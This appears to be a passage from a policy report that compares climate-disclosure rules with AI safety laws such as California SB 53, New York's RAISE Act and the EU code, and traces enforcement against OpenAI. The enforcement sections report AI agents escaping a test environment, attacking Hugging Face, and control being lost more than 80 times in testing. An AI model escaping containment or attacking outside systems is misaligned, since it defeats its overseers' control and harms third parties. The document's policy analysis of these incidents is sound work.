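| EU rule on green claims | A published plan behind any claim to consumers about future environmental performance | An independent expert and national authorities | National fines; in some cross-border cases the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected | Member states had to apply it from 27 September 2026 |
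| EU packaging regulation | Recyclable packaging and minimum levels of recycled plastic | National authorities | Set by each country | General application date of 12 August 2026; main targets start in 2030 |
| California SB 253 | Annual Scope 1 and 2 emissions from companies with revenue above $1 billion, with Scope 3 from 2027 | Assurance firms and the state's air regulator | Up to $500,000 a year | The regulator set a first deadline of 10 August 2026 |
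| California SB 261 | A report on climate-related financial risk every two years from companies with revenue above $500 million | The state's air regulator | Up to $50,000 a year | An appeals court blocked enforcement in November 2025 while it considered a challenge |
| US federal climate rule | Climate risks and, for larger listed companies, significant Scope 1 and 2 emissions | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Penalties under securities law | The SEC suspended it in April 2024, before it took effect, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025 |

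The EU rule on green claims comes closest to making a pledge checkable. A company that advertises "climate neutral by 2040" must have a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, dates and resources. An independent expert must verify progress regularly, and consumers must be able to read the findings. But the rule covers only what companies tell consumers, so a company can avoid it by not advertising its target. The rule also does not require companies to have a target.

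The packaging regulation goes further by requiring results. From 2030, single-use plastic drinks bottles sold in the EU are due to contain at least 30% recycled plastic, and from 2040 at least 65%. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo could lower their own recycling goals with an announcement, but they cannot change these minimums. The minimums also apply to companies that never made a pledge.

Older laws against misleading statements can also apply to voluntary claims. In 2024 the coffee company Keurig paid $1.5 million to settle SEC charges over its claims that its pods could be recycled. It had reported that tests showed recyclers could process them, without mentioning that two large recycling companies had serious doubts and did not plan to accept them. A statement about the future is harder to prove false, because a company can miss a target it sincerely meant to meet.

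### What AI companies must now publish

AI laws mostly cover the first three steps. They forbid misleading statements and require companies to publish documents, but let each company decide how safe its models must be.

| Scheme | What companies publish | Who can check | Maximum penalty | May a company weaken its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
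| New York RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and model reports | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from January 2028 | A safety framework, model reports and summaries of audits | An independent auditor every year, the attorney general and the state emergency agency | Civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek | Yes, if it publishes material updates within 30 days |
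| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of frameworks and model reports where these help to reduce severe risks; the regulator gets the full versions | The European Commission's AI Office | Under the law behind the code, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but it must send the AI Office the new version and its reasons, and still comply with the law |
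| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a common questionnaire | Readers only | None | Yes |

#### California

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch". ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's findings, in which legislators accepted that smaller companies' models might one day require further legislation.

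SB 53 requires a company to obey its own framework, which is the law's most important feature for anyone tracking pledges. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists failure to do so as a violation, alongside failing to publish a document or report an incident. A company could already face a lawsuit under older laws for misleading the public about its safety practices, but SB 53 made breaking the framework a violation in itself.

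SB 53 still lets a company change its framework. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability, and its new model scores 55. Releasing the model would break the law. But the company could first raise its limit to 60 and then release the model legally, provided that it published the new limit and a justification within 30 days.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. Outsiders cannot read what was redacted, but an investigator could later ask for it.

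Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects staff who report serious risks, and National Law Review notes that whistleblowers who win in court can recover their legal fees. These protections could bring out evidence that no scorecard can collect.

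#### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of frontier AI companies. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that companies must publish a redacted summary of the auditor's report and share the audit with the state. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own safety framework. This resembles assurance of emissions data, since an auditor could approve a company that follows a weak framework. Most of the law takes effect in 2028, but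 its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance takes effect in January 2027.

#### The EU code and the G7 questionnaire

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this some other way. The AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It can also demand documents and evaluate models itself, so it may see much more than the researchers behind a scorecard can.

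The G7 scheme, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run since February 2025, sets the format companies must use but doesn't require them to publish anything. Companies that take part answer the same questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD posts their replies. This makes the answers easier to compare than the letters companies sent to the Brennan Center. But nobody verifies the content, and a company can stop reporting without a penalty.

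### Enforcement against AI companies so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, although The Midas Project has repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking it. The first accusation concerned safeguards that GPT-5.3-Codex's high rating for hacking should have triggered. OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A court could now settle such a dispute, which no scorecard could do. But the dispute also shows why a company might prefer vague wording, since a rule with several plausible meanings is harder to break.

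The accusation in September 2026 is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

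OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had tested these models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for hacking. The missing tier for hacking may therefore be mainly a paperwork failure. The gap is more serious for loss of control, which The Midas Project says the older framework does not assess at all.

The Midas Project cannot take OpenAI to court over this, since only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. If a court found three violations, the fines would be at most $3 million. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. A small fine could still matter if the court's finding worried customers or investors, but the record on missed climate targets gives little reason to expect that.

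#### The attorney general's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) notes that the state did not consider the attack reportable under SB 53. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

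On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

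California's suit against OpenAI shows that a company's voluntary statements can become evidence against it even without an AI-specific law. The suit could also cost OpenAI far more than SB 53 would. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct.

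The state also issued subpoenas, which scorecard researchers cannot do. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Legal powers may reveal more than a questionnaire, but a company can still resist them.

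### The case for staying voluntary

The US government has continued to favour voluntary promises. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. In late September 2026, he and the leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord that voluntarily commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. That phrase alone gives outsiders little to score.

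#### Speed

Disclosure laws can take years to put in place. In 2008 the UK Parliament told the government to require carbon reporting by April 2012 or explain why it had not. According to Grewal, the government gave its explanation in March 2012, announced the rule that June and applied it to financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the state has until January 2029 to set up a register of auditors. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, had about nine months to publish their frameworks.

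But companies that promise quickly can still be slow to deliver. Mistral still had no full framework 16 months after that deadline. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, although its author, Scott Wiener, had first tried with a broader bill, introduced in February 2024, that the governor vetoed. Voluntary schemes can also speed up legislation. SB 53 requires a kind of document that several companies were already writing, so legislators did not have to invent one.

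#### Candour

A company that can be sued over its statements has a reason to make fewer of them. In 2025 the US arm of the meat company JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million to settle New York's claim that it had misled consumers about reaching net-zero emissions by 2040. It also agreed to describe net zero by 2040 as a goal rather than a commitment. The new wording is more honest if JBS had no adequate plan, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to the target.

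Companies also worry about trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes xAI's challenge to a different California law, which requires companies to disclose what data they train their models on. xAI argued that such data is valuable because it is not public.

Legislators can reduce these problems without giving up liability. SB 53 protects a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time, and it allows redactions. California's SB 253 protects honest mistakes in Scope 3 figures, which are hard to measure. Sensitive material can go to a regulator instead of the public. A duty to publish also makes silence risky, whereas a company in a voluntary scheme can say nothing. But a law can't easily make a company volunteer an ambitious promise, so promises will probably still become somewhat less ambitious.

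#### Room to experiment

AI safety testing is new, and a law could lock in a poor method. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's audit laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, made a related objection to the Illinois audits, saying they would require "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported.

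The objection is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies design and revise their own tests and thresholds. The UK carbon rule also let companies choose their method of calculation, as long as it was robust and widely accepted. TechNet's complaint applies more strongly to audits, because an auditor cannot objectively check a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

Letting companies experiment with their own rules also makes them hard to compare. A law could let methods vary while requiring a few common facts, such as when a company tested a model, which threshold it applied, who approved the release and whether the framework had changed since the previous model. Scorecards would then have the same basic evidence for every company the law covers, including those that never answer a survey.
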